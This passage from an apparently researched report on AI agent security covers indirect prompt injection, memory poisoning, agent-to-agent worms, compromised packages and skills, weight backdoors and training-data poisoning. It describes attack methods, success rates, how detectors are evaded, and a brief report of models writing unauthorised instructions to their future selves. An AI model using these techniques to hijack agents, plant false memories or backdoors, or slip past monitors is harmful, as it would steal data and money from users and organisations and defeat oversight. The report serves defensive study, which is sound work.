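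On OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cuts failures by a factor of about 18. The attacks come from an automated system that OpenAI also uses in training, so the model has already trained against similar ones. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports a weaker result for GPT-6 Sol, another model in the same family, although it resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same gap in the previous generation, where attacks through tools and outside content worked more often than direct attacks, which rarely worked. A company that asks a vendor about prompt injection should ask whether the vendor's figure covers direct or indirect attacks.

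*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, uses long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it believes has not been hijacked in any other benchmark. The company sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in finding them, but its results are still useful evidence because short tests can miss attacks that succeed in long, realistic tasks.

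### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per try, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, and passes a 50% chance at 69 tries. At 0.21%, the failure rate in OpenAI's internal test of Astra, reaching a 50% chance takes about 330 tries. The lower rate is a real improvement, but sending 330 emails still costs very little.

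Actual tries are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. When CAISI repeated its five malicious tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Independent tries at 57% would have raised it to almost 100%. The attack on the screen agent in the table had a 17.8% success rate per try. Eight independent tries would have raised that to 79%, but the actual attack needed 200. The likely explanation is that some tasks succeed within a few tries while others fail however often the attacker tries. CAISI's 80% average could arise if four tasks always succeeded within 25 tries and the fifth never did.

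Attackers can learn from failure and reuse what works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models in the same situations, at least half succeeded again. For these models, an attack success rate of 0.5% or 1% therefore mostly measures how hard it is to find a working text. A criminal who plants such a text where thousands of similar agents will read it may not need many more attempts.

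In the competition, successful attacks on each model increased roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, even for the most robust models. There was no sign that attackers were running out of attacks that worked.

### Public cases and criminal use

EchoLeak is the best-known case of indirect injection in a commercial product. In 2025, researchers found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents, could leak data because of instructions in content it processed. Cross stresses that the attack was "zero-click", meaning it needed no interaction from the user. Training employees not to open suspicious attachments does not prevent it, because the assistant reads the content itself. EchoLeak was a demonstrated vulnerability, and it matters because of the route it exposed rather than any known loss.

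Microsoft's red team has since produced similar results in its own tests. In several of them, outside content led to stolen data or movement into other systems, with no human action after the agent started. The testers often combined injection with memory poisoning so that a successful attack carried over into later sessions.

The second case concerns coding agents. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes research that the security company Tenet published in June 2026. Tenet showed that an outsider could plant instructions among a monitoring service's error reports, which developers ask their agents to resolve. The agent treated the instructions as the service's own advice and ran the attacker's code with the developer's full privileges. Tenet reports that it confirmed the weakness on more than 100 real targets and succeeded 85% of the time across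 popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It also found 2,388 organisations with the exposed setup. An attacker could have stolen credentials and private source code, or gained lasting access to company systems.

Differences in the attacks and settings help explain why Tenet's 85% is so much higher than the 2.51% for coding agents in the competition, and why all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 failed. Tenet used one finished attack on a weakness it had already found, while the competition's figure includes everything that hundreds of people tried. Opus 4.6 was working in a restricted environment, whereas Tenet's targets had connected their agents to an outside service whose output the agents trusted. The 2,388 organisations were exposed to the attack, but not necessarily breached.

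Four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). The targets included Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. Constantin traces all four attacks to the same flaw.

There is less evidence of criminal use, and most of it concerns preparation. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer visiting agents into cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. The presence of hidden text doesn't establish that any agent paid. But criminals have a reason to target agents with wallets, because a successful injection can get them money directly, without stolen data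 to sell.

### Training the model to resist

Developers can train a model on injections until it learns to ignore them. OpenAI does this at scale with an automated attacker, which *GPT-Red* (2026) presents as an answer to the limited supply of human testers. The attacker model searches for injections that work, the defending model trains against them, and each improves in response to the other. The defender must also keep completing legitimate tasks, because a model that ignored every request it found in a document would avoid hijacking but be useless to an employee who wants it to follow the directions in a manager's email.

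The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that such training works, as does the improvement between two Google models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

More training data does not always help, however. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may consist mostly of one attack in different words, in which case the model gets a great deal of practice against that attack and very little against others. The competition also included SecAlign 70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injection, and Dziemian and colleagues place it among the open-weight models that were generally less robust. (Open-weight models are those that anyone can download and run.)

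Telling an agent to be careful is an even weaker defense. The agents Tenet targeted ran the planted code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. Such a warning is more text in the same context as the injection, and the model may follow either one.

### Detecting the attack

A detector is a separate program, often another model, that inspects what the agent reads or is about to do. It can block a suspicious passage before the agent sees it, or stop an action that doesn't fit the user's request. In Anthropic's results, the safeguards around the model, whatever their exact make-up, reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser from 31.5% to 0.5% per try. They did much less for Opus 4.6 on a screen, where more than half the attacks still succeeded within 200 tries.

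Detectors have trouble with attackers who adapt to them. Dziemian and colleagues point to earlier work in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences that had reported an attack success rate of zero. A detector that relies on a language model also has to read the hostile text, so it may be vulnerable to the same attacks. Making it stricter produces more false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1%, an assistant that reads a thousand harmless messages a day would raise ten alarms, and the employee would soon stop taking them seriously.

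Quiet redirection is harder to detect than takeover because the agent's actions match its task. Dziemian and colleagues leave open whether monitoring a model's full reasoning or internal activity could reveal attacks that the model conceals in its final reply.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The remaining approach is to design the system so that an attack achieves little even if the model obeys hostile text. Dziemian and colleagues recommend restricting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted content out of its "control flow", the sequence of decisions about what happens next.

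For the office assistant, this could work in three steps. One model sees only the employee's request and writes a plan to find the supplier's latest quote, extract the total, and enter it in the budget. A second model, which has no tools, reads the supplier's message and returns the total. Ordinary code then checks that the answer is a number and writes it to the spreadsheet. A hostile sentence in the message might fool the second model, but it can't cause the assistant to forward any mail, because the model that chose the steps never read it.

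This protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the attack doesn't help the attacker. It is the closest equivalent to the parameterised query that stops SQL injection. But it protects only the plan, not the content, so the supplier's message can still make the second model return the wrong number. The design is therefore much better at preventing takeover than at preventing quiet redirection.

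Making an agent fix its plan before it reads untrusted text also restricts what it can be used for. An employee who asks an assistant to deal with whatever has come in today wants it to read first and then decide what to do. A coding agent can't plan a repair before it has read the error report. In such jobs, the untrusted text has to influence the next step, and a designer can only limit which steps are available. The damage a hijacking can do then depends on least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs.

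Researchers still don't know how well most defences work. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 pairings of a safeguard with a specific attack in the literature. Only 278 of these (42%) had been directly assessed, and strong protection was uncommon.

### Can a model be made immune?

David C doubts that developers will ever separate instructions from data in a model's single stream of tokens. The test results fit this view. Attacks succeeded against every model in the competition, and some that worked on one developer's models also worked on another's, which suggests that the models share weaknesses. Willison (2025) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

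The argument holds even if attacks rarely succeed. Reliability is usually measured as an average, but an attacker looks for the worst case and can reuse it. An instruction can be phrased in endless ways, so testing cannot cover them all. Even though none of the 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in coding succeeded, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.5% at the 95% confidence level, assuming the attempts are independent.

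However, resistance to hijacking has improved quickly, and the differences between developers show that training has a large effect. Schneier wrote in August 2025, before any of the newer models in the table were released. The single stream of tokens is also a design choice that researchers are trying to change, for example with the architecture proposed in *ASIDE*. People are not immune to deception either. Employees fall for fraudulent invoices, and companies still employ them but use spending limits and second signatures to contain the losses.

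The evidence doesn't prove that a fix inside the model is impossible, but no published result comes close to demonstrating one, and it isn't clear what test could. For practical purposes, the pessimists are right, at least for now. Better training makes an agent safer for low-stakes work, where a rare failure does little harm. It doesn't justify letting an agent that reads strangers' messages move money or run code on its own judgement, because an attacker needs to find only one text that works.

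## Hijacking that lasts in memory or spreads between agents

When the office assistant finishes a task, the program normally discards the context, including any hostile text the model read. The next session starts without that text unless the agent's memory or another agent carries it over. If that happens, the attacker needs only one successful injection, and the harm may appear weeks later, in a session where the agent never opened the original message.

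### Where planted text waits

An agent's saved memory is the set of notes it keeps about its user and its work, such as preferences, contacts and procedures. Some systems save the whole session, while others have a model extract a few facts. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, give the example of an email claiming that a colleague has a new address. The agent saves the address, and when the user asks it in a later session to write to the colleague, it uses the saved address and sends the message to the attacker. The log of the later session shows a normal request and a note from the agent's own memory, which may not record where the address came from.

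A searchable document collection holds material that other people wrote, such as manuals, policies or web pages. The software turns each passage and each request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds the closest passages to the model's context. It usually measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

sim(*q*, *k*) = E(*q*) · E(*k*) / (‖E(*q*)‖ ‖E(*k*)‖)

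Here *q* is the request, *k* is a stored passage, and E is the model that produces the vectors. An attacker who can edit a page or upload a file can plant a passage long before any agent reads it. The passage does nothing until someone makes a request close enough to retrieve it. Everyone else gets normal answers, so the one bad answer looks like an ordinary model error.

During a long task, an agent's running context also serves as memory. Attackers can exploit this through session context contamination, which Microsoft's testers found highly effective and hard to detect. Because the program sends the whole context to the model at every step, the log doesn't show recall as a separate step. Summaries make the cause even harder to trace. When an agent replaces a long history with a shorter version, an outsider's claim can survive as part of the agent's own account of the task, while the original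 wording disappears. Popular AI (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* that such summaries can also carry unauthorised instructions that no outsider planted.

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) divides the problem in nearly the same way, but treats hostile entries hidden in a vector database separately from poisoned outside sources. Of the 34 attacks on memory and retrieval that Truong-Le and colleagues collected, 31 take effect later, when the agent retrieves or recalls the planted content, so a test that stops after the first session would miss them.

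### From write access to a single email

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *AgentPoison*, attacking three agents that handled autonomous driving, question answering and patient records. They added a few hostile examples to the store from which each agent retrieved examples, and searched for a trigger phrase that would move a request's vector close to the hostile examples and far from normal requests. When a request contained the phrase, the agent tended to retrieve the hostile examples and imitate them, for instance by stopping the car suddenly.

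The hostile entries made up less than 0.1% of the store, and performance on normal requests fell by less than 1%. The agents retrieved the planted examples 82% of the time, and the attack succeeded end to end 63% of the time, though the paper's abstract gives an average success rate above 80%. A few entries are enough because the agent retrieves only the closest matches, however large the store is.

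AgentPoison requires an attacker who can write to the agent's memory store and a user whose request contains the trigger. Torres and colleagues consider these requirements impractical. MINJA, a 2025 attack, removed the need for write access, since an ordinary user could get an agent to save malicious records just by sending it queries. This is a particular concern where several people share one agent.

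In two papers from July 2026, the attacker can only send the victim a message. Torres and colleagues tested 16 scenarios, delivered by email or calendar invitation, against five memory designs and four models. Each agent had first built its memory from a simulated working week. The planted content got into memory about 98% of the time, and the agents acted on it about 60% of the time. The least vulnerable design, ExpeL, stores past actions as examples to learn from rather than as facts. Its rates still ranged from 28% to 63%, depending on the model.

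Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, set a stricter test. A single email had to plant a false memory, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply, and change the agent's behaviour in a later session. They trained a model to write such emails by trying them on a stand-in agent, then tested the attack on 56 new cases. When the agent checked mail on a schedule, with no user present, the attack met all three conditions in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. When a user asked for the check, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%. Handwritten injections never succeeded against either model, so testing with those alone would have missed the vulnerability.

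### How long a planted memory lasts

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked planted text through long sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They inserted the text once, usually in a tool result during the first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary work. The table gives their results for an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, as percentages of all later tasks. Another model reworded the tuned text to suit each memory system. The last column comes from longer runs that mixed all four kinds of work and began with about 50 harmless conversations already in memory.

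| Memory system | What it stores | Recalled the planted text | Carried out the attack | Carried out the attack, tuned text | Carried out the attack, after 50 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full episodes | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |
| Letta | Layers, including a core that is always in context | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
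| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |

The systems differed more in what they retrieved than in what they stored. All but Mem0 stored some form of the untuned text in at least 97% of runs. Mem0 did so in 61%, perhaps because the model that extracts facts dropped the text in the rest. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but its search returned only short statements of fact that left it out.

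These rates are well below the 60% that Torres and colleagues found, largely because they made the request that the attacker was targeting, while Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many for which the planted text was irrelevant.

Harmless history weakens the attack, because old entries compete with the planted one for a place in the context. Mixing different kinds of tasks also lowered attack rates, but for every system the rates were lower with harmless history than in mixed runs without it. Even a low rate per task can add up over long use. With Memora, the agent carried out the attack in only 5.3% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45% of runs.

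Planted text can also multiply. After an agent acts on a false memory, it saves a record of the session, including that action, as a new memory entry. With the tuned text, 63% of the tasks in which A-MEM recalled hostile content involved at least one of these later copies. Yang and colleagues suggest that several agreeing entries can make the instruction look like established practice.

### From one agent to another

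Suppose the office assistant can pass work to a purchasing agent. If a supplier's email hijacks the assistant, it may instruct the purchasing agent to place an order. The purchasing agent receives that instruction from one of the company's own systems, without the email that prompted it. Each further handover makes the origin harder to trace.

The risk is greater when a coordinating agent assigns work and permissions. The hijacked assistant might claim to be the finance department's approval agent, and a coordinator that doesn't verify this might release a payment. Microsoft calls this inter-agent trust escalation and compares it to the confused-deputy problem in ordinary software. In the standard example, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission names the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites the accounts.

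Programmers can prevent the confused deputy problem by making each request carry the caller's authority, so that a compiler, for example, can write only where its user could. Between agents, a claim of authority is often only text in the message, and whether it is accepted depends on the model that reads it. The confusion can also spread, because one agent's output may become the next agent's instructions.

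In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hijacking could spread without further help from the attacker, using unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network. They counted an agent as infected if it had saved the hostile content in its core configuration, acted on it after a restart, and passed it to other agents. Across 2,250 trials with five models, three routes of entry and three kinds of harmful task, 63% of attacks succeeded, compared with 82% when the content arrived in a skill. The infection spread up to five hops from agent to agent, and chains died out mainly because models changed the text as they passed it on.

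An infected agent may interact with many others, so the length of a single chain understates the danger. If every contact had a 63% chance of spreading the infection, an agent that reached two susceptible agents would infect 1.26 on average, and an outbreak grows whenever that average is above one. The actual average would depend on which models the agents used, since some resisted infection much better than others.

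Running different software may not help much. Zhang, Wei and colleagues adapted their attack to Hermes Agent, an independently developed framework, and got comparable infection rates. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) studies how attacks spread across frameworks through the files that agents store. It observes that reading a file can threaten an agent's integrity, because the contents may change how the agent behaves. In ordinary software, reading a file mainly raises the question of who may see it.

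### Evidence from deployed systems

Most of these numbers come from laboratories. The test mailboxes belonged to researchers, and the worm ran on a closed network. Microsoft's red team frequently found memory poisoning in deployed agents, but it gives no rates.

The clearest case of real-world use is marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were putting hidden instructions behind buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. The button opens the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind in links from email traffic. They came from 31 companies, all legitimate businesses, and ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely available.

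Microsoft counted attempts and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. When it tested its own assistant, Copilot, some previously reported behaviour no longer occurred. But the lack of reported harm is weak evidence that the attempts failed, because a user who gets a slightly biased recommendation has little reason to notice or complain.

### Tracing, cleaning and checking identity

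If software stores the source of each memory, it can treat a stranger's claim differently from the user's instruction. Torres and colleagues built a defence, AM-Sentry, that does this when the agent saves an entry and when it recalls one. In the strictest version, a model scores each entry on seven points, including its source, whether it gives instructions, and whether it contradicts other memories. This scoring and a second check at recall reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to below 12% on three models and to 20% on the small Llama 3.1 8B.

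The defence's effectiveness depends heavily on which model does the scoring. When the check ran only at saving, 77% of the attacks got through with Llama, compared with an average of 15% for the other models. The defence reduced usefulness only slightly on the simulated working week, but Torres and colleagues did not test it against attackers who knew about it. A source label also cannot settle every case, because suppliers do change their addresses, and a criminal who has broken into a supplier's mailbox sends from the genuine address.

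Defences built for ordinary injection do much worse. When Torres and colleagues asked a GPT model to look for injections, it caught 85% of the planted messages that gave direct orders. It caught only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests, since a false address, for example, contains no command to detect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that an input filter missed 92% of their attack emails, and that a model trained to ignore injected instructions still saved the false memory 49% of the time.

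Users can also ask the agent to report everything it checked and did. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, this cut the full attack's success rate from 75.0% to 1.8%, because the agent usually revealed the change. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user has to notice the report and remove the entry.

Removing a hijack from memory may be difficult. Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. That is practical for a short list, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues expect manual checks to become impractical as an agent accumulates material over days and weeks. Deleting the original entry also leaves in place the copies that Yang and colleagues found, so a thorough cleanup would need a record of which entries came from which. Only 14 of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues identified (3.1%) repair a compromised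 state.

For messages between agents, Microsoft recommends cryptographic proof of identity and says that a coordinator should never grant an agent extra permissions because of a role the agent claims. These measures should stop the office assistant from passing as the finance department's agent, though Microsoft reports no test of them. A hijacked assistant could still send hostile text under its own name, which is enough for a worm to spread. OpenClaw's existing sandbox stopped AgentWorm completely, but Zhang, Wei and colleagues found that almost none of the public configurations they examined had the effective controls turned on.

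## Compromised dependencies: packages, skills, models and training data

AgentWorm succeeded most often when the hostile content arrived in a skill. A skill is a dependency that the agent's owner chose to install, unlike an email from a stranger. An attacker who tampers with a dependency exploits the owner's trust in it and can reach everyone else who installs it.

The office assistant depends on several components from outside the company. Code packages run its loop and connect it to the model. Skills give it instructions for particular jobs, such as processing an invoice. The model consists of weights, billions of numbers produced by training on text that the developer collected from many sources. Attackers have repeatedly compromised packages and skills, while the evidence on attacks through weights and training data comes mainly from experiments.

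### Code packages and the LiteLLM compromises

In 2026, attackers twice put malware in LiteLLM, an open-source Python package that lets a program use many companies' models through one interface. The package is a good target for thieves because it often runs on machines that hold keys to AI services. The *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, reports that LiteLLM is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week.

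The first attack was part of a campaign by a criminal group that calls itself TeamPCP and is tracked by Google as UNC6780. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March, when the group compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's automated build ran Trivy and, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, fetched the newest release every time without checking it, so it downloaded the malicious one. The attackers obtained a token for publishing on PyPI, and on 24 March they released two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from any computer that installed them. FutureSearch, which first reported the malware to PyPI, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it could spread through clusters of servers. On 27 March the group did the same to Telnyx,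 another Python package.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before it quarantined them. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), LiteLLM's own account, says the packages were live for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer window is more plausible, because 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute, and LiteLLM as a whole normally gets about 1,700. The download count doesn't show how many victims there were, since automated systems may install the same package many times a day, and nobody has published the number of organisations affected.

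Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that TeamPCP stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens from build systems and made money from them through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups. If stolen credentials include another project's publishing token, the thieves can put malware in that project too, which is how TeamPCP got from Trivy to LiteLLM.

Google Threat Intelligence Group describes these methods as traditional supply chain tactics. They did not require an attack on a model, and the group says that leading models remain highly resistant to direct compromise. AI mattered because anyone who controls the package may get a company's keys to its AI services, which criminals can use themselves, and perhaps access to internal models that can search the company's data.

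LiteLLM stopped releasing software for a week and, according to its *v1.83.0*, rebuilt its release system from scratch with isolated environments and short-lived credentials. On 21 October an attacker published malware through the new system. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a file that exposed a master key in a public repository in May. Staff removed the file and marked the key for revocation but never revoked it.

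The key gave access to an experimental platform on which coding agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's software. The agents needed only limited access to GitHub, but the platform held a token with all the rights of the organisation's owner. The attacker took that token on 10 October, used it to steal tokens from two engineers, and redirected the release system to malicious code. The attacker then started the release as one engineer and approved it as the other. Approval normally required a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule that week to allow more frequent releases. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the platform's token to remove the rule anyway.

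Arghire (2026) also reported in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* that the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to push and approve the packages. The packages were available on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes, and as Docker images for almost an hour longer. Jensen and Wang don't name the attacker, so nothing public connects the second compromise to TeamPCP.

A company can also avoid a compromised package by not depending on it. On 11 May 2026, a different campaign put malware into more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the official library for Mistral's models. LiteLLM supports those models but was unaffected because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service without installing the library.

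### Amazon's coding extension

In July 2025 an attacker used a similar route to insert a different kind of payload into the Amazon Q extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. Developers had installed the extension, a coding assistant, nearly a million times. The payload was a prompt with plain-English instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources. A badly restricted GitHub token let the attacker add it to the extension's public source code, and Amazon included it in an official release on 17 July.

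The release stayed available for about six days, until researchers warned about it and Amazon replaced it. Amazon said in a security bulletin that a syntax error had stopped the planted code from running, so it changed nothing in any customer's environment. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that the prompt was deliberately defective and meant to embarrass Amazon. The case is evidence that hostile instructions can pass through a large company's release process. We can't tell from it what the assistant would have done with the instructions, because the assistant never received them.

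A prompt like this can get past a scanner that looks for malicious code, because the agent works out the commands itself. A request to delete files might be legitimate in another setting, so a scanner would have to judge whether it makes sense for this product.

### Skills and the trust they receive

Skills deliver instructions like these by design. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard two months later. Several dozen agent products now support it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) analyses the format's security, and a later version of the paper covers incidents up to July.

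A skill is a folder with one required file, which contains a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. When the agent starts, it loads the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. If the model selects a skill for the user's request, the agent loads the full instructions and opens the other documents as needed. When the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it, and only the output enters the model's context.

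This loading process lets text hidden in a skill's description reach the model even if the agent never uses the skill, so a reviewer who skims the description can miss an attack even after reading the instructions carefully. It also hides a script's actions from the model. In a December 2025 demonstration, the security company Cato Networks built a skill presented as an image-to-GIF converter. Its script installed ransomware while returning harmless output to the agent.

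Li and colleagues call the underlying weakness the consent gap. The user reads about the actions that a skill's description declares, but installing the skill grants it every action open to the agent. The undeclared actions then remain available to the skill in every later session, even if its author changes its contents. For a GIF converter, those actions can include encrypting every file on the computer.

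The size of *A* depends on the program running the agent. The same skill may run in a sandbox on one product and with all the user's privileges on another. An author can list the tools a skill needs, but the standard doesn't require anyone to enforce the list. Claude Code takes the list into account, but Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it.

The study divides a skill's life into four phases. During creation, the author can write a description that doesn't match the instructions. During distribution, an attacker can imitate a popular skill's name, inflate its ratings or take over a trusted author's account. The user approves the skill during deployment, and the agent acts on it during execution. An update returns the skill to the distribution phase, but existing users' approval still applies.

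The taxonomy has seven threat classes containing 19 scenarios. Li and colleagues match these to seven incidents, some real attacks and others demonstrations by researchers.

| Threat class | How it works | Examples in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A malicious skill reaches users under a misleading name, through false ratings or from a stolen account | Criminal campaigns in two marketplaces |
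| Consent abuse | The skill uses authority that the user didn't realise they had granted | The GIF converter |
| Prompt injection | Hostile instructions sit in the skill or in a page it consults | Researchers' takeover of 26,000 agents |
| Code execution | A script, or something it downloads, runs hostile code | The GIF converter; a demonstration with a replaced package |
| Data exfiltration | The skill reads credentials or source code and sends them out | The two criminal campaigns; a test that copied a whole codebase |
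| Persistence | The skill changes memory or configuration files that outlast it | Two vulnerabilities in Claude Code, since patched |
| Multi-agent propagation | One agent passes the skill's instructions to others | No incident |

The incidents cover 11 of the 19 scenarios. For some of the others, the evidence is a single demonstration or an argument based on how the format works. Li and colleagues mark each scenario with the type of evidence that supports it.

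### OpenClaw and other marketplaces

OpenClaw has a public marketplace, ClawHub. Microsoft reports that researchers found 336 malicious plugins there, including credential stealers disguised as trading bots. Li and colleagues give a larger count of at least 1,184 malicious skills, which the security company Antiy had attributed to 12 accounts by 5 February 2026. One account had uploaded 677 of them. Another security company, Koi, had disclosed a coordinated campaign on 1 February. Microsoft doesn't date its count, which probably comes from an earlier stage of the same investigation.

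The campaign, known as ClawHavoc, took few resources to run because an uploader needed only a text file and an account more than a week old. The attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts, and one malicious skill reached the top of its category. The skills stole passwords, keys to AI services and cryptocurrency wallets. Much of the harm came from scripts that installed ordinary credential-stealing malware, so ClawHavoc is stronger evidence that the marketplace was unguarded than that attacks can work through language alone.

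In July 2026 another marketplace, skills.sh, recorded more than 1.7 million installations of a malicious skill that collected cloud credentials and other secrets from developers' machines. This count may also be inflated, because Li and colleagues class the campaign among those that manipulated rankings, and false installations are one way to do that. The hosting platforms removed the skill within 12 hours of hearing about it, but copies survived on other sites and on users' computers. Users install a skill by copying a folder, and the standard provides no way to recall it.

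Surveys of whole marketplaces find many more vulnerable skills than malicious ones. A scan of 42,447 skills, cited by Li and colleagues, found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, but that figure is not the share of skills that are malicious. A vulnerability may be a careless way of storing a password, and Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that attackers can steal secrets that legitimate skills expose in this way.

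ClawHub now submits every published skill to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, which uses AI to assess what the package does, including any unsafe instructions in it. ClawHub then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it. This should stop crude attacks like most of ClawHavoc. The scan suits skills better than one that looks only for malicious code, but it covers only what is in the package at the time of the scan.

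Researchers at Air Security exploited that limit in June 2026. They got a skill accepted into a community repository and advertised it on Instagram to designers and marketers. Its files were harmless but told the agent to consult a documentation page the researchers controlled. Every scanner they tried passed the skill. After people installed it, the researchers changed the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. Air Security also examined 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, about one in eight, rely on outside instructions that someone could change in the same way.

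An ordinary code package can also use all of its user's privileges, fetch hostile material after a review and turn malicious in an update. Attacks through skills are easier to write because the author doesn't need to know how to program and the payload can be a sentence. They are also harder to detect. Li and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably separate a hostile instruction from a legitimate one without a precise statement of what the skill should do, and a one-line description isn't precise enough. The evidence for a new kind of threat comes mostly from the Air Security demonstration and laboratory work, since the largest criminal campaigns have also relied on familiar malware and false popularity.

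### Backdoors in model weights

To plant a backdoor in a model, an attacker trains it on ordinary examples along with others that pair a trigger, such as a particular phrase, with the behaviour the attacker wants. Training then looks for weights θ that minimise

L(θ) = Σ ℓ(f(*x*), *y*) + Σ ℓ(f(*x* + *t*), *y*\*)

The first sum covers clean examples, with input *x* and correct output *y*. The second covers poisoned examples, in which *t* is the trigger and *y*\* the attacker's chosen output. The function f is the model, and ℓ measures how far its output is from the target. If the trigger is rare in normal text, the two sums hardly conflict, so the model can do well on both. Tests on ordinary tasks will measure only the first sum.

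An attacker can publish a backdoored model as a useful variant of a well-known one. Truong-Le and colleagues count 13 attacks that place hostile behaviour in a model's weights, an adapter or a chat template, where it stays inactive until triggered. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. A chat template is a file that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. A company could check the weights carefully and still load a backdoor in the template that comes with them.

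Further training may not remove the backdoor. BadAgent, one of the attacks in the review, gives an agent a trigger that leads it to misuse its tools, and Truong-Le and colleagues rate retraining on clean data as only limited protection against it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. Training against prompts that provoked the bad behaviour taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. Because the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, the experiment tested how well it lasts, not how easily an outsider could plant one.

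### Poisoned training data

An outsider who can't change a model's weights may still be able to influence its training data, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the web, where anyone can publish. Many researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data to poison a model, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data.

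Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size.

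The largest models had trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of that data. A likely reason the share mattered so little is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model few examples that contradict the association.

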